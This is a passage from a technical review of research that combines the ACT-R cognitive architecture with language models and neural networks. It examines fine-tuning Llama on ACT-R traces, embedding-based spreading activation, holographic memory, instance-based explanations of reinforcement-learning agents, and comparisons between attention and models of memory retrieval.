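A trace contains much of the information that the prompt leaves out. In the second experiment, Wu and colleagues joined the padded vectors of 240 traces to Llama's last hidden states for the same prompts. A regression then predicted choice plus strategy with an accuracy of 0.71, both with and without the trace vectors. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) was 0.9535 with them and 0.9553 without.

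This result is surprisingly poor, because the traces contain the answers. The production names indicate the strategy, and a printed message usually gives the chosen section. A regression on intact traces should be nearly perfect. Either the compression and padding destroyed the answers, or the regression failed to use them.

Wu and colleagues offer three possible reasons. The trace vectors were only about a tenth the size of Llama's, padding may have diluted them, and 240 traces may be too few. Fitting the regression to the trace vectors alone would help narrow this down. If it did well, the trace vectors still contained the answers after compression, and Llama's larger vector obscured them. The journal version of the paper leaves this experiment out.

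Llama's hidden state alone also scored better here (0.71) than in the first experiment (0.42), although the target was the same. The 240 cases probably had a more uneven mix of answers, which would make the correct answer easier to guess. Accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how common each answer was.

### Fine-tuning on 2,012 decisions

The third experiment changed Llama itself. Wu and colleagues put a classification layer on top of the last hidden state and trained the system to reproduce VSM-ACTR's choices. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each original weight matrix *W* and trains a small correction to it:

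$$W' = W + BA$$

*B* has only a few columns and *A* only a few rows, so training adjusts far fewer numbers than *W* contains. Training made ten passes through 80% of the decisions. The table compares the result with the baselines that Wu and colleagues report, the regression from the first experiment, and a constant forecast calculated here.

| Predictor of VSM-ACTR's choice | Accuracy | NLL |
|---|---|---|
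| Random guessing | 0.4826 | 0.6931 |
| Llama 2 13B, untuned | 0.3564 | 1.1330 |
| Llama 2 13B, unchanged, with logistic regression | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Llama 2 13B, fine-tuned | 0.6576 | 0.6534 |
| Constant forecast, if 64% of choices are the same | 0.64 | 0.6534 |

The fine-tuned model beats random guessing by 0.6931 − 0.6534, or about 0.04 nats per decision (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms). This equals 0.06 bits, compared with the one bit carried by a choice between two equally likely options. The model gave the actual choice a geometric mean probability of about 52%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

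Untuned Llama is a weak baseline, so the improvement over it looks much larger. Its accuracy is 0.36, worse than a coin toss, and a logistic regression on its unchanged hidden states raises that to 0.64. Fine-tuning adds less than two percentage points more and does not improve the NLL. With about 400 held-out decisions, the margin of error on the accuracy is nearly five points either way.

Even the 0.64 accuracy may not require any knowledge of the task. If VSM-ACTR chose one section 64% of the time, a predictor that ignored the prompt and always forecast a 64% chance of that section would have an accuracy of 0.64 and an NLL of 0.6534, which matches the fine-tuned model's NLL to four decimal places. The papers do not report how often VSM-ACTR chose each section, but the untuned model's accuracy suggests a similar split. Untuned Llama was right 35.64% of the time, and a model that always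 gave the less common answer would be right 36% of the time under a 64–36 split.

The training record also fits this explanation. The loss on held-out data started at about 0.64 and barely moved over the ten passes. Wu and colleagues take this stability as a sign of effective learning, but it is also what one would expect from a classifier that quickly learned how common each answer was and then nothing more. However, they chose the dataset size to allow about 1,000 examples per answer, and if the answers were evenly split, 66% would be a modest but real gain. Counting the two answers would show whether they were.

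Regardless of the split, Llama trained only on the decision codes and received no buffer contents, productions or utilities, so even perfect accuracy would show only that the model had learned VSM-ACTR's behaviour.

### Adding an averaged trace to an early layer

Only the fourth experiment put trace vectors inside the network. The fullest account is in the symposium paper, where Wu and colleagues use the smaller 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They averaged the padded vectors of 240 randomly chosen traces and standardised the result. They then added this single vector $\theta$, scaled by a multiplier *c*, to the hidden states $h_t$ at one early layer:

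$$h_t \rightarrow h_t + c\,\theta$$

The rest of the procedure was the same as before, with a classification layer and LoRA training on the 2,012 decisions. The vector was also trainable.

On held-out decisions, this model had an average NLL of 0.65, compared with 0.904 for untuned Llama 2 7B. To isolate the vector's effect, Wu and colleagues compared it with the same model fine-tuned without the vector. The average NLL was slightly lower with the vector and varied less across the ten passes, but they show this only in a graph, without giving the numbers. The variation across passes measures how smoothly one training run went, not whether the difference would survive a second run. In the cover letter for the journal version, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the preliminary results show "limited improvement".

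The design gives little reason to expect more. The vector $\theta$ is the same for every prompt, so it cannot encode the state of a module on a given trial. The imaginal buffer's contents and the utilities change between a simulated manager's first decision and its tenth, but $\theta$ does not. At most, it could encode something true of all the runs, such as a general preference for one section, which Llama can learn from the decisions anyway.

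Averaging also mixes unrelated steps. In the published trace, the novice decision takes 25 lines, the intermediate one 30 and the expert one 61. A run that begins with a novice decision therefore starts its second decision at line 26, while a run that begins with an expert decision is still on its first. The average at that position combines the selection of a new strategy with a step from a defect calculation.

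Another problem is that, before training, the trace vector is effectively an arbitrary direction in Llama's hidden-state space. Wu and colleagues took the idea of adding it from activation steering, in which researchers add a vector to a network's hidden states to change its behaviour. Researchers usually compute that vector from the network's own hidden states, for example by subtracting its states on one set of prompts from its states on a contrasting set, so later layers already respond to it. The trace vector comes from a different network and is then transformed with PCA, so its coordinates don't correspond to those of Llama's hidden states. Training a matrix to translate between the two spaces would be better.

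Because the vector is trainable, it might also lose some or all of its original content, depending on its scale. The training algorithm, Adam, typically changes each coordinate by no more than about the learning rate, here 0.00001, per update. The reported settings imply some 1,600 updates, so a coordinate could move by about 0.016 in total. If the standardised coordinates have a typical size of 1, training hardly changed the vector. But if Wu and colleagues scaled the whole vector to length 1, its 4,096 coordinates have a typical size of 0.016, and training could have replaced the content completely. Comparing the vector before and after training would show how much it changed.

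### The missing comparisons

The most useful control for the fourth experiment would be a random vector of the same size, trained in the same way. If it lowered the NLL as much as the trace vector did, the benefit would come from having an extra trainable vector and not from ACT-R. Vectors made from shuffled traces would test only whether the order of the steps matters. Each version should be run with several random seeds, since a slight difference between two single runs could easily be chance. All the experiments also need a majority-class baseline, which always predicts the more common answer.

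To test whether module states help, researchers would need a different vector for each trial. They would have to build it from the buffers and utilities just before VSM-ACTR decides, because a full trace would contain the answer. They could then swap the vectors between trials. If the language model had learned to use the states, its predictions should get worse.

The results do not include a baseline that uses chain-of-thought reasoning, which means writing out intermediate steps before answering, although the abstracts of all three papers say that the new method does better than one. The claim is still in the Wu and colleagues abstract in the symposium's official record. The untuned Llama in the results wrote no reasoning, and Wu and colleagues read off the probabilities it gave to the answers. The slides list the baselines as random guessing, the pretrained model and a model fine-tuned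 without the vector.

In an appendix to the journal version, Wu and colleagues show two chain-of-thought answers each from GPT-4 and Google Gemini to the same factory problem. Each system contradicted itself. Gemini cited the higher equipment effectiveness of pre-assembly in both answers, but concluded in one that speeding up pre-assembly was safer and in the other that it was riskier. These examples are not a baseline, because nobody scored the answers against VSM-ACTR's 2,012 decisions, and VSM-ACTR's decision on a problem also changes as it learns.

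### What peer review changed

One of the journal's two reviewers asked for a major revision, and the other recommended acceptance. According to the cover letter from Wu and colleagues, the first reviewer found the paper unclear and repetitive, questioned what was new about the method, and asked whether a language model fine-tuned on ACT-R traces has any advantage over ACT-R alone. The second wanted more discussion of the approach's theoretical limitations.

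Wu and colleagues cut the paper from 29 pages to 23, reorganised it, clarified the notation and rewrote the discussion of limitations. They did not add ACT-R as a baseline, because they regard it as the teacher and not a competitor. This is reasonable, since the score measures agreement with VSM-ACTR and a language model could hardly beat VSM-ACTR at that. But they could have shown how predictable VSM-ACTR's choices are by running it a second time on the same problems and counting how often the two runs agree. An accuracy of 66% would nearly match the agreement between runs if that were 70%, but would fall well short of it if it were 95%.

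The abstract also changed, from reporting better task performance and better grounded decisions in the 2024 version to reporting "better representations of human decision-making behaviors" in the journal version. But the test data contain only VSM-ACTR's decisions, not human ones. The chain-of-thought comparison remains in the journal version.

### Later work

Llama 2 is several generations behind the language models of late 2026, so the untuned scores are weak evidence of how a current model would respond to the same prompt. A newer model would not necessarily match VSM-ACTR better. If it were better at judging which section is safer to speed up, it might agree more often with VSM-ACTR's expert decisions and less often with its novice ones.

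*A Dynamic and High-Precision Method for Scenario-Based HRA Synthetic Data Collection* (2025) describes a related way of training on simulated thought. A language model writes "cognitive trajectories" organised around five functions, such as detection, understanding and decision-making, and the project fine-tunes Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model, for tasks in the semiconductor industry. Unlike ACT-R traces, these trajectories do not follow memory equations or utility rules, because a language model wrote them to resemble human thinking. Training on them could teach a network to describe a plausible sequence of mental steps, but the sequence would not test any particular theory of how the mind produces those steps.

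Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, start from human data instead. They use outcome-based rewards to train a language model to write out reasoning that explains people's risky choices. This avoids the question of whether a simulated manager behaves like a real one, but there is no cognitive architecture to check the written steps against.

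Other projects use language models to build cognitive models that run in an architecture. *NL2GenSym* (2025) uses them to turn natural language into rules for Soar, and *Evaluating LLM Translation for Prompt-Enhanced ACT-R and Soar Models* (2026) examines their use in translating models for the two architectures. This could reduce the work of writing productions by hand. The architecture then runs the rules, so each step can be inspected even if the workings of the language model that wrote them cannot.

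## Using network embeddings inside ACT-R's memory

*Integrating language model embeddings into the ACT-R cognitive modeling framework* (Meghdadi, Duff and Demberg, 2026) keeps ACT-R's memory equations but uses embeddings to set the strength of the links between words. The best model's predictions have a rank correlation of 0.51 with people's reaction times to 6,631 word pairs. Word length and frequency alone reach 0.48, so the embeddings improve the predictions only slightly.

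### Word similarity as spreading activation

In a lexical decision task, people see a string of letters and press a key to say whether it is a word. They recognise "ski" faster if "snow" appeared just before it, an effect called associative priming. In ACT-R, the first word (the prime) is held in the imaginal buffer and spreads activation to related chunks, which speeds up retrieval of the second word (the target). The standard version links two words only if they share an attribute that the modeller has entered by hand, such as *domain: winter*, which is impractical for thousands of words.

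Meghdadi and colleagues replace the attributes with the cosine between the two words' embeddings, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and near 0 for unrelated words:

$$S_{ji} = S \cdot \max(0, \cos(v_i, v_j))$$

Here $v_j$ is the embedding of the prime, $v_i$ is that of the target, and *S* sets the maximum strength of a link.

Cosines are symmetric, so this formula makes "termite" prime "wood" as much as "wood" primes "termite". The fan effect predicts a difference, because "wood" has many associates and should send less activation to each. To approximate the fan effect, Meghdadi and colleagues subtract from the cosine a penalty equal to the average cosine between the prime and its 20 nearest neighbours. A word with many close neighbours then primes each of them less.

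The hybrid model used embeddings from Word2Vec, a 2013 method that gives each word one fixed vector, and from BERT, a 2018 language model with 12 layers. BERT's vectors tracked reaction times best when taken right after the first layer, and vectors from the newer Gemma-2B did no better. Since most of BERT's computation happens after that layer, the hybrid provides little evidence about how BERT processes language.

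### From a cosine to a reaction time

Consider "pimple" followed by "zit". The Word2Vec cosine is 0.54, the penalty for "pimple" is 0.49, and the best-fitting *S* is 4. The published formula multiplies the difference between the first two numbers by *S*, which gives a spreading activation of only 0.20 and would speed up the response by less than 20 milliseconds. But the reported prediction falls by 114 milliseconds. That matches a model that subtracts the penalty *after* multiplying by *S*:

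$$4 \times 0.54 - 0.49 = 1.67$$

The same calculation comes within a millisecond of the predictions for the six other listed pairs with equally rare targets. It is also closer to ACT-R's own formula, $S - \ln(\mathrm{fan}_j)$, in which *S* does not multiply the penalty.

The retrieval equation then turns activation into time. Its exponent *f* is 0.364 here, so an extra 1.67 units multiply the retrieval time by

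$$e^{-0.364 \times 1.67} \approx 0.54$$

The reported times imply that retrieving "zit" takes about 250 milliseconds without priming and 136 with it. Reading the word, selecting productions and pressing the key take another 550 milliseconds, so priming reduces the predicted total from 800 to 686.

People took 800 milliseconds on average, so the embedding made this prediction worse. For the reverse pair, "pimple" after "zit", it lowered the prediction from 842 to 729 milliseconds, closer to the 713 that people took. Meghdadi and colleagues suggest that the slightly different penalties of the two primes may have contributed to the contrast, but that difference accounts for only about one millisecond. Nearly all of the 43 milliseconds between the two predictions comes from the three extra letters in "pimple", at 14 milliseconds each. Their other suggestions are more plausible: the model assigns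 both words the same frequency although "pimple" is more common, and it ignores the unusual spelling of "zit".

### What the reaction times test

The human data come from the Semantic Priming Project, in which 512 native English speakers responded to related and unrelated word pairs. Meghdadi and colleagues used the trials where the target appeared 200 milliseconds after the prime, which leaves little time for deliberate guessing. They compared several versions of the model and a linear regression on length, frequency and cosine. The table gives the Word2Vec results, and the BERT correlations differ from these by at most 0.01.

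| Model | Rank correlation with human times | Root-mean-square error (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Word length only | 0.30 | 282 |
| Frequency only | 0.42 | 70 |
| Length and frequency | 0.48 | 73 |
| Cosine only | 0.20 | 200 |
| Length, frequency and cosine | 0.50 | 80 |
| Length, frequency, cosine and fan penalty | 0.51 | 76 |
| Linear regression | 0.51 | 65 |

Adding the cosine improves the ranking of the pairs but makes the predicted times less accurate. This is partly because Meghdadi and colleagues took the retrieval parameters from an earlier model of the task without primes. Spreading activation can only shorten a predicted time, and nothing in the model compensates. They did tune *S*, but on the same pairs they used to test the model, so a fairer comparison would tune it on some pairs and test it on others.

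The improvement from the fan penalty is statistically significant (p = 0.02), and Meghdadi and colleagues regard it as unexpected support for asymmetric priming, since many earlier experiments found equal priming in both directions. But the penalty varies little in their examples, from 0.37 to 0.54, which changes retrieval time by about 6%. In the classic experiments, going from one fact per person to three lowers the link strength by $\ln 3$, or 1.10. The penalty also removes priming from weakly related primes, which could improve the fit even if fan did not matter. Subtracting the same constant for every prime would show how much of the gain depends on differences in fan.

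The regression ranks the pairs as well as the best ACT-R model, although it had the advantage of fitting all its parameters to these data. The overall correlation therefore gives no reason to prefer ACT-R's equations to a straight line. Better evidence for the equations is that similarity speeds up responses to rare words more than to common ones, in both people and the model. ACT-R predicts this because a given amount of priming shortens every retrieval by the same proportion, and rare words take longer to retrieve. The 1.67 units that save 114 milliseconds on a 250-millisecond retrieval would save only 46 milliseconds on a 100-millisecond one.

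These results, which all come from the combined model, show that the embeddings contain information about which words people associate and that ACT-R's memory can make some use of it. Word2Vec has no retrieval process and takes no longer to look up "zit" than "ski", so the timing comes entirely from the equations the modellers added.

### Chunks as vectors

The hybrid above stores chunks as symbols and uses vectors only to link them. West and colleagues note that a chunk can also be a vector itself. *Holographic Declarative Memory* (Kelly and Reitter, 2017) describes a replacement for ACT-R's declarative module in which chunks are vectors.

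Each value, such as *red*, has two vectors. One is random and fixed, and serves as the value's name. The other is learned, and is the sum of all the questions to which the value is the answer. When the chunk *colour: red, shape: square* arrives, the module adds the question "What colour is the square?" to the learned vector for *red*. It builds the question as

$$q = (P_{\text{colour}}\,\Phi) * (P_{\text{shape}}\,e_{\text{square}})$$

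where $e_{\text{square}}$ is the name vector of *square* and $\Phi$ is a placeholder for the missing answer. Each *P* shuffles the coordinates in a way specific to one slot, and $*$ is circular convolution, which combines two vectors into one of the same length. To answer a question later, the module returns the value whose learned vector has the highest cosine with it.

The fan effect follows from the geometry. If a person has studied sentences placing a hippie in *f* locations, the learned vector for *hippie* is the sum of *f* questions, $q_1 + \dots + q_f$. Random vectors with many coordinates are nearly at right angles, so if each question has length 1, the sum has length $\sqrt{f}$, and its cosine with any one question is

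$$\cos = \frac{1}{\sqrt{f}}$$

The value is 1 for one location, 0.71 for two and 0.58 for three. Retrieval slows as the fan grows, although nobody entered a fan or a link strength.

Kelly and Reitter report that the vector model's retrieval times have a correlation of 0.91 with human times in a fan experiment, compared with 0.95 for standard ACT-R. Both models predict a retrieval time of about 0.23 seconds when each word has a fan of one. When both words have a fan of three, standard ACT-R predicts 0.49 seconds, but the vector model predicts only 0.35 seconds if its vectors are exactly at right angles. The correlations don't reflect this difference because correlation doesn't measure the size of an effect.

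The vector module also has no base level, and it forgets because noise gradually accumulates in its vectors. Its recall of 20-word lists still correlates with human data slightly better than the standard module's (0.90 versus 0.87, with parameters set by hand for both). Good recall data therefore cannot establish that a memory, human or artificial, contains a quantity like base level.

*Hey Pentti, We Did It Again!* (Tomkins-Flanagan, Hanley and Kelly, 2025) explains that chunks with similar structure and content lie close together in this memory. This arrangement follows from how the module builds its vectors, unlike the clusters of trace vectors from the manufacturing model, so finding it would not be a discovery. The journal article *Holographic Declarative Memory* (Kelly, Arora and colleagues, 2020) extends the approach to procedural memory and utility estimation.

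As a tradeoff, the module no longer stores whole chunks. A request can have only one unknown, so a production that needs a complete chunk has to ask about each slot separately. Ray and Dancy, in the *Proceedings of ICCM 2025* (edited by Hough and Sibert), try to solve this by attaching a time code to values that arrived together. Their results are preliminary, and two codes generated with the same settings differed greatly in noise. Until someone solves the problem, the module's contents will be harder to read than those of standard ACT-R.

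So far the name vectors have been random, with no neural network involved. Lo and Kelly propose using embeddings learned from text as the module's input, to simulate an experiment in which people study a list of related words and then falsely recognise a related word that was not on it. Random name vectors could not represent similarities between words before the module had processed any text.

### Decisions from remembered instances

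Models can also use ACT-R's memory to make decisions. *Applying Generative Artificial Intelligence to cognitive models of decision making* (Malloy and Gonzalez, 2024) describes instance-based learning, in which a person chooses by recalling similar past situations instead of applying abstract rules. Each instance is a chunk with the features of a situation, the action taken and the outcome. The features can come from a neural network, and the choice of features matters a great deal.

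In a 2025 proceedings paper, Mehrabi and Rajivan model how people respond to phishing emails. An earlier model stored an embedding of each email's full text and predicted people's responses with just under 60% accuracy. Mehrabi and Rajivan instead used survey answers about 396 emails to train a small network that predicts, from an email's embedding, how people would describe the email, such as whether it asks for action, mentions a deadline or looks like spam. The memory model then compared emails by these predicted descriptions. The weighted votes of ten simulated people, each built from one participant's responses, predicted responses with 81% accuracy on held-out data from the same experiment and 72% on a second set of 241 emails.

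The improvement looks smaller next to a baseline that always predicts the more common response. Mehrabi and Rajivan also report precision and recall, and if those measures refer to one of the two possible responses, they imply that people gave that response about a third of the time. The baseline would then score about 67% on the first set and 66% on the second, higher than the model that used full-text embeddings. The new model also uses a different sentence encoder, so the descriptions may not account for all of the improvement.

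If the descriptions do help, it may be because a similarity measure works better without hundreds of irrelevant coordinates. That would be true even if people don't remember emails as short lists of features, as Mehrabi and Rajivan suggest they do. The small network does provide evidence about what information the embedding contains, because it can recover much of what people say about an email from the embedding.

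### A memory model of a game-playing agent

Researchers have also used instance-based memory to explain another network's decisions. In *Explaining Decisions of a Deep Reinforcement Learner with a Cognitive Architecture*, Somers, Mitsopoulos and colleagues (2018) trained a network by trial and error on a small task in the strategy game StarCraft II. A soldier has to reach a beacon, and an orange beacon is worth more than a green one. The network learned to click on the most valuable beacon in view. When the green beacon lies directly between the soldier and the orange one, a human expert would send the soldier around it, but the network's click sends the soldier into it, which earns the lower reward and ends the round.

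Somers and colleagues wanted to know whether the network had a concept of "blocking". They stored instances that each recorded which beacons were present, whether green blocked orange, what an expert would do, and a 256-number vector from one of the network's layers. In a new situation, the ACT-R model retrieved the instance with the most similar vector, regardless of its other contents, and predicted that instance's action.

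The model retrieved "go around" in 64% of blocked cases and 51% of unblocked ones. If the vectors distinguished blocked from unblocked paths, it would have retrieved "go around" for blocked paths and "select orange" for unblocked ones. Somers and colleagues conclude that the network has no category for blocking. A two-dimensional map of the vectors supports this, because blocked and unblocked situations overlap completely on it, while green-only and orange-only situations form separate groups.

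This study examines the network's internal state as well as its behaviour, so it provides evidence about what information the network contains. But the layer it examines chooses the *type* of action, such as a click, while a separate branch chooses where to click. Going around an obstacle depends on where to click, so the other branch could contain information about blocking. Even the examined layer seems to distinguish the situations slightly, since the rates were 64% and 51%, and vectors with no information about blocking should give equal rates. A probe could measure this difference more directly than a flattened map.

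### Salience as a derivative

In a follow-up, Somers, Mitsopoulos and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive-Level Salience for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, asked which features of a situation influence a decision. They replaced the retrieval of one instance with *blending*, an ACT-R mechanism that combines all of them. For numerical outcomes, the blended value is usually a weighted average:

$$V = \sum_i P_i v_i, \qquad P_i = \frac{e^{M_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{M_j/\tau}}, \qquad M_i = A_i + \mu \sum_k \mathrm{Sim}(f_k, x_{ik})$$

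Here $v_i$ is the outcome stored in instance *i*, for example 1 if the agent clicked on orange and 0 if it did not. $M_i$ is the instance's match score, which adds its ACT-R activation to the similarity between each current feature $f_k$ and the stored feature $x_{ik}$. The constant $\mu$ sets how heavily mismatches count. (Attention in a language model also averages stored values with softmax weights, but a shared formula does not make the two processes the same.)

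The *salience* of a feature is the rate at which *V* changes as the feature changes. Let $s_{ik}$ be the derivative of $\mathrm{Sim}(f_k, x_{ik})$ with respect to $f_k$. The match score then changes at the rate $\mu s_{ik}$. The weights have to sum to 1, so an instance gains weight only if its score rises faster than the average:

$$\frac{\partial P_i}{\partial f_k} = \frac{\mu}{\tau} P_i \Big(s_{ik} - \sum_j P_j s_{jk}\Big)$$

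Multiplying by the outcomes and adding up gives the salience:

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial f_k} = \frac{\mu}{\tau} \sum_i P_i \Big(s_{ik} - \sum_j P_j s_{jk}\Big) v_i$$

The 2019 paper omits the final $v_i$ from the formula. Without it, the positive and negative terms cancel and every salience is zero. *Cognitive Salience of Features in Cyber-attacker Decision Making* (Cranford, Somers and colleagues, 2020) gives the complete formula. The sign of the salience gives the direction of a feature's influence, and the absolute value gives its strength.

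Somers and colleagues tried the method on a simulated drone-loading system with known faults. The system always loads food and radios, never loads water, and loads first aid only on request. The memory contained all sixteen combinations of needs. For food, radios and water, the saliences were zero or close to zero, which is correct because requests don't affect whether the system loads those items. For first aid, only the request for first aid had a large salience.

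Somers and colleagues also examined a case in the beacon game where green blocked orange. The memory model correctly predicted that the network would click on orange. The orange beacon had the largest salience, the green beacon a small negative one, and "blocking" a larger negative one. Somers and colleagues take these values, and the lack of any "go around" action, as a sign that the network never formed the concept of blocking. But if blocking made no difference to the decision, its salience should be close to zero, as it was for the drone's faulty items. A negative value means that in the memory model, more blocking makes a click on orange less likely.

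### The stand-in problem

Salience describes the memory model, which is only a stand-in for the network. A small example shows how the two can diverge. Suppose a network looks only at whether the orange beacon is present, and the memory contains two instances:

- Orange is present, green blocks it, and the network clicks on orange ($v = 1$).
- Only green is present, and the network does not click on orange ($v = 0$).

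Suppose the new situation matches the first instance, similarity is minus the squared difference, and $\mu$ and $\tau$ are 1. The second instance mismatches on two features, so the weights are 0.88 and 0.12. The salience of orange is $0.88 \times 0.12 \times 2$, or 0.21. Blocking has the same values in memory as orange, so its salience is also 0.21, even though the network does not use it. Adding an instance in which the network clicks on an unobstructed orange beacon reduces the salience of blocking only to 0.12, compared with 0.16 for orange.

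The drone test avoided this problem because its sixteen combinations made the needs independent of each other. Beacon situations are not balanced this way, because green can block orange only when both are present.

Closer agreement with the network's choices does not solve the problem. Mitsopoulos, Somers and colleagues (2020), in *Cognitive Architectures for Introspecting Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, recorded a network and an expert human player each playing 500 games in which they had to reach a goal guarded by a predator. A memory model of the network predicted about 85% of the network's held-out moves, and a model of the human predicted about 75% of the human's. When the models played the game themselves, each reached the goal in 94% of games, compared with 100% for the network and 98% for the human.

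The models also reproduced a difference in style. Both players sometimes stood still to lure the predator away from the goal, but the human tended to approach it head-on and the network diagonally. The salience results for this tactic were sensible, with the angle to the goal mattering most on the move before the pause and the distance to the predator mattering most for the pause itself. Mitsopoulos, Somers and colleagues (2022) argue in *Toward a Psychology of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Cognitive Architecture* that modelling people and networks in the same terms can help users see where the two differ.

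That is a reasonable use of a stand-in, since a compact description of behaviour can be useful even if the mechanism is wrong. But the 2020 paper describes the model as "intended to mimic behavior". The network computes its moves from an image through layers of learned weights, and it doesn't store past games or look them up when it plays. Two systems can make the same choice in every recorded situation and still respond differently to a small change in one feature, and salience is supposed to measure that response.

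These stand-ins also retain little of what is distinctive about ACT-R. According to Cranford and colleagues, the models of trained networks run without the equations for recency and frequency, because there is no reason to expect such a network's memory to decay. This leaves an average of past choices weighted by similarity, a standard statistical technique that does not depend on any theory of the mind.

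Cranford and colleagues used the equations to study people. In their game, players choose which of six computers to attack while two defenders guard some of them, then decide whether to continue after a warning that may be a bluff. People attacked in about 80% of trials, although a perfectly rational player would attack in 33%. The memory model's attack rate correlated with the human rate across trials at 0.73. Its saliences for reward, penalty and risk of being caught all declined with experience, as expected if the model was learning that the targets were equally good on average. ACT-R is meant to explain human memory, so in this case the model is at least a theory of the system it describes. However, the saliences are predictions about how people weigh the features, and fitting the attack rate does not confirm them.

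Researchers could check such predictions directly in a game-playing network by moving the green beacon in and out of the soldier's path, keeping everything else as similar as possible, and measuring how the network's probability of clicking near the orange beacon changes. If the salience of blocking predicted the direction and relative size of that change across many layouts, the stand-in would be a good guide to what influences the network. Researchers would still have to examine the network's hidden states to find out whether it retrieves and blends instances.

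## Comparing attention with models of human memory retrieval

ACT-R's memory and the attention heads of a language model both use a softmax to weight stored items. With suitably chosen vectors, the two formulas are the same. But the attention formula also matches at least four other theories of memory. In the experiment that comes closest to testing a prediction specific to ACT-R, a language model did the opposite of what was predicted.

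Attention can resemble human memory by sharing an equation, a pattern of behaviour, or a causal role, meaning that removing the corresponding part does similar damage in both. A shared equation is the easiest to establish and the least informative, because two systems can apply the same formula to entirely different quantities.

### The two formulas

ACT-R retrieves chunk *i* with probability $P(i)$, and an attention head gives token *i* the weight $w_i$:

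$$P(i) = \frac{e^{A_i/\tau}}{\sum_l e^{A_l/\tau}}, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{q \cdot k_i/\sqrt{m}}}{\sum_l e^{q \cdot k_l/\sqrt{m}}}$$

In ACT-R activation, $A_i = B_i + \sum_j W_j S_{ji}$, the sum over cues is already a dot product, and one extra coordinate takes care of the base level:

$$q = (W_1, \dots, W_n, 1), \qquad k_i = (S_{1i}, \dots, S_{ni}, B_i), \qquad q \cdot k_i = A_i$$

If $\tau$ replaces $\sqrt{m}$, the attention weights equal ACT-R's retrieval probabilities.

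| ACT-R | Attention |
|---|---|
| Cues in the goal and their weights | Query |
| A chunk's links to the cues and its base level | Key |
| ACT-R activation | Dot product of query and key |
| Noise $\tau$ | Scaling factor $\sqrt{m}$ |
| Content that arrives in the buffer | Value |

Attention could also reproduce the effect of repeated use. Suppose a text mentions a fact several times, and a head lowers the score of a mention $t_j$ tokens back by $d \ln t_j$. Each mention then gets a weight proportional to $t_j^{-d}$, and their total weight is proportional to $\sum_j t_j^{-d}$, which equals $e^{B_i}$. ACT-R also weights the fact in proportion to $e^{B_i}$ when $\tau$ is 1. A network could therefore behave as if it had base levels without storing them. None of the studies below looked for a head that does this.

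### Where ACT-R and attention differ

If two memories have retrieval probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, ACT-R retrieves the first three times out of four and the second the rest of the time. An attention head with these probabilities as its weights always returns 0.75 of the first value plus 0.25 of the second. ACT-R can also blend memories, which it calls chunks, but Laird lists a separate buffer for that, and ordinary retrieval returns a single chunk.

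Attention also depends only on differences between scores. Adding 2 to every score leaves the weights unchanged, whereas adding 2 to every ACT-R activation makes retrieval faster and failure less likely. In the fan effect, if several facts about a lawyer compete, the lawyer's fan lowers all their activations equally, so their relative odds stay the same but retrieval takes longer. An attention head has no such delay, since it does the same amount of arithmetic whether its weights are concentrated or spread out.

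*A computational investigation of sources of variability in sentence comprehension difficulty* (2017) uses ACT-R to model comprehension in people with aphasia, a language impairment caused by brain damage. Reducing the activation that spreads from the goal narrows the activation gap between the right memory and its competitors, and more retrievals fail because activation falls below the threshold. Shrinking an attention head's query also makes its weights more even, but the head still returns a mixture of values instead of failing.

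ACT-R and language models also treat time differently. In ACT-R, the base level of a fact used once falls from −1.15 after ten seconds to −4.09 after an hour. A language model receives token positions but not the time, so an hour's pause before the next message changes nothing unless the text mentions it.

Stocco and colleagues note that ACT-R's declarative memory retrieves only one chunk at a time. By contrast, GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, and each of the 144 heads computes a weighted average for every token. Heads in later layers take their queries and keys from vectors that earlier heads have changed, so a single act of recall may involve several heads in different layers.

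### Other theories that fit the same formula

In sparse distributed memory, which Pentti Kanerva published in 1988, each memory and each of many simulated neurons has an address, a long string of zeros and ones. The system copies a memory into every neuron whose address differs from the memory's in at most *d* places. To recall something, it averages the contents of all neurons within *d* places of the cue. A memory close to the cue shares many neurons with it, so that memory counts heavily in the average even though the system doesn't use a softmax.

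*Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (Bricken and Pehlevan, 2021) shows that the number of shared neurons falls almost exponentially as the distance between cue and memory grows. Attention likewise computes an average with exponential weights. The two match only if queries and keys have length 1 and a suitable scaling factor $\beta$ replaces $1/\sqrt{m}$. The match breaks down when the distance exceeds 2*d* and no neurons are shared, but such distant memories have almost no weight.

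Bricken and Pehlevan also examined translation networks that normalise their queries and keys and learn $\beta$ in training. The learned values were between 10 and 25, within the range where sparse distributed memory works well. Bricken and Pehlevan regard this as weak evidence, because they calculated the range for random memories, and a trained network's vectors are far from random. The comparison is also incomplete for networks with stacked layers, which have to learn the addresses for each layer, whereas Kanerva's theory takes addresses as given.

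Earlier work derived attention from modern versions of the Hopfield network, a classic model of associative memory. *Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation* (2021) extends the comparison to the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine, which models the hippocampal formation, a brain region involved in memory and navigation. The model's retrieval step is attention without the softmax, and a variant includes the softmax.

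The attention formula matches many theories of memory retrieval because it is generic. It compares a cue with stored items, turns the similarities into weights and takes an average. The theories differ in where the similarities come from and what happens to the result, so a formal match is not evidence for ACT-R over its rivals. Such evidence would have to involve ACT-R's more distinctive assumptions, such as power-law decay or the logarithmic penalty for fan.

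### CMR and induction heads

Researchers have compared the context maintenance and retrieval model (CMR) with language models in more detail than any other theory of memory retrieval. CMR explains how people recall lists of words. It is not an ACT-R module and has no productions, buffers or base levels. In free recall, people study a list and then name the words in any order. After recalling one word, they tend to continue with a word from a nearby position in the list, more often a later one than an earlier one.

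CMR explains this with a context vector that drifts as each word arrives:

$$t_i = \rho\, t_{i-1} + \beta\, t_i^{\text{in}}$$

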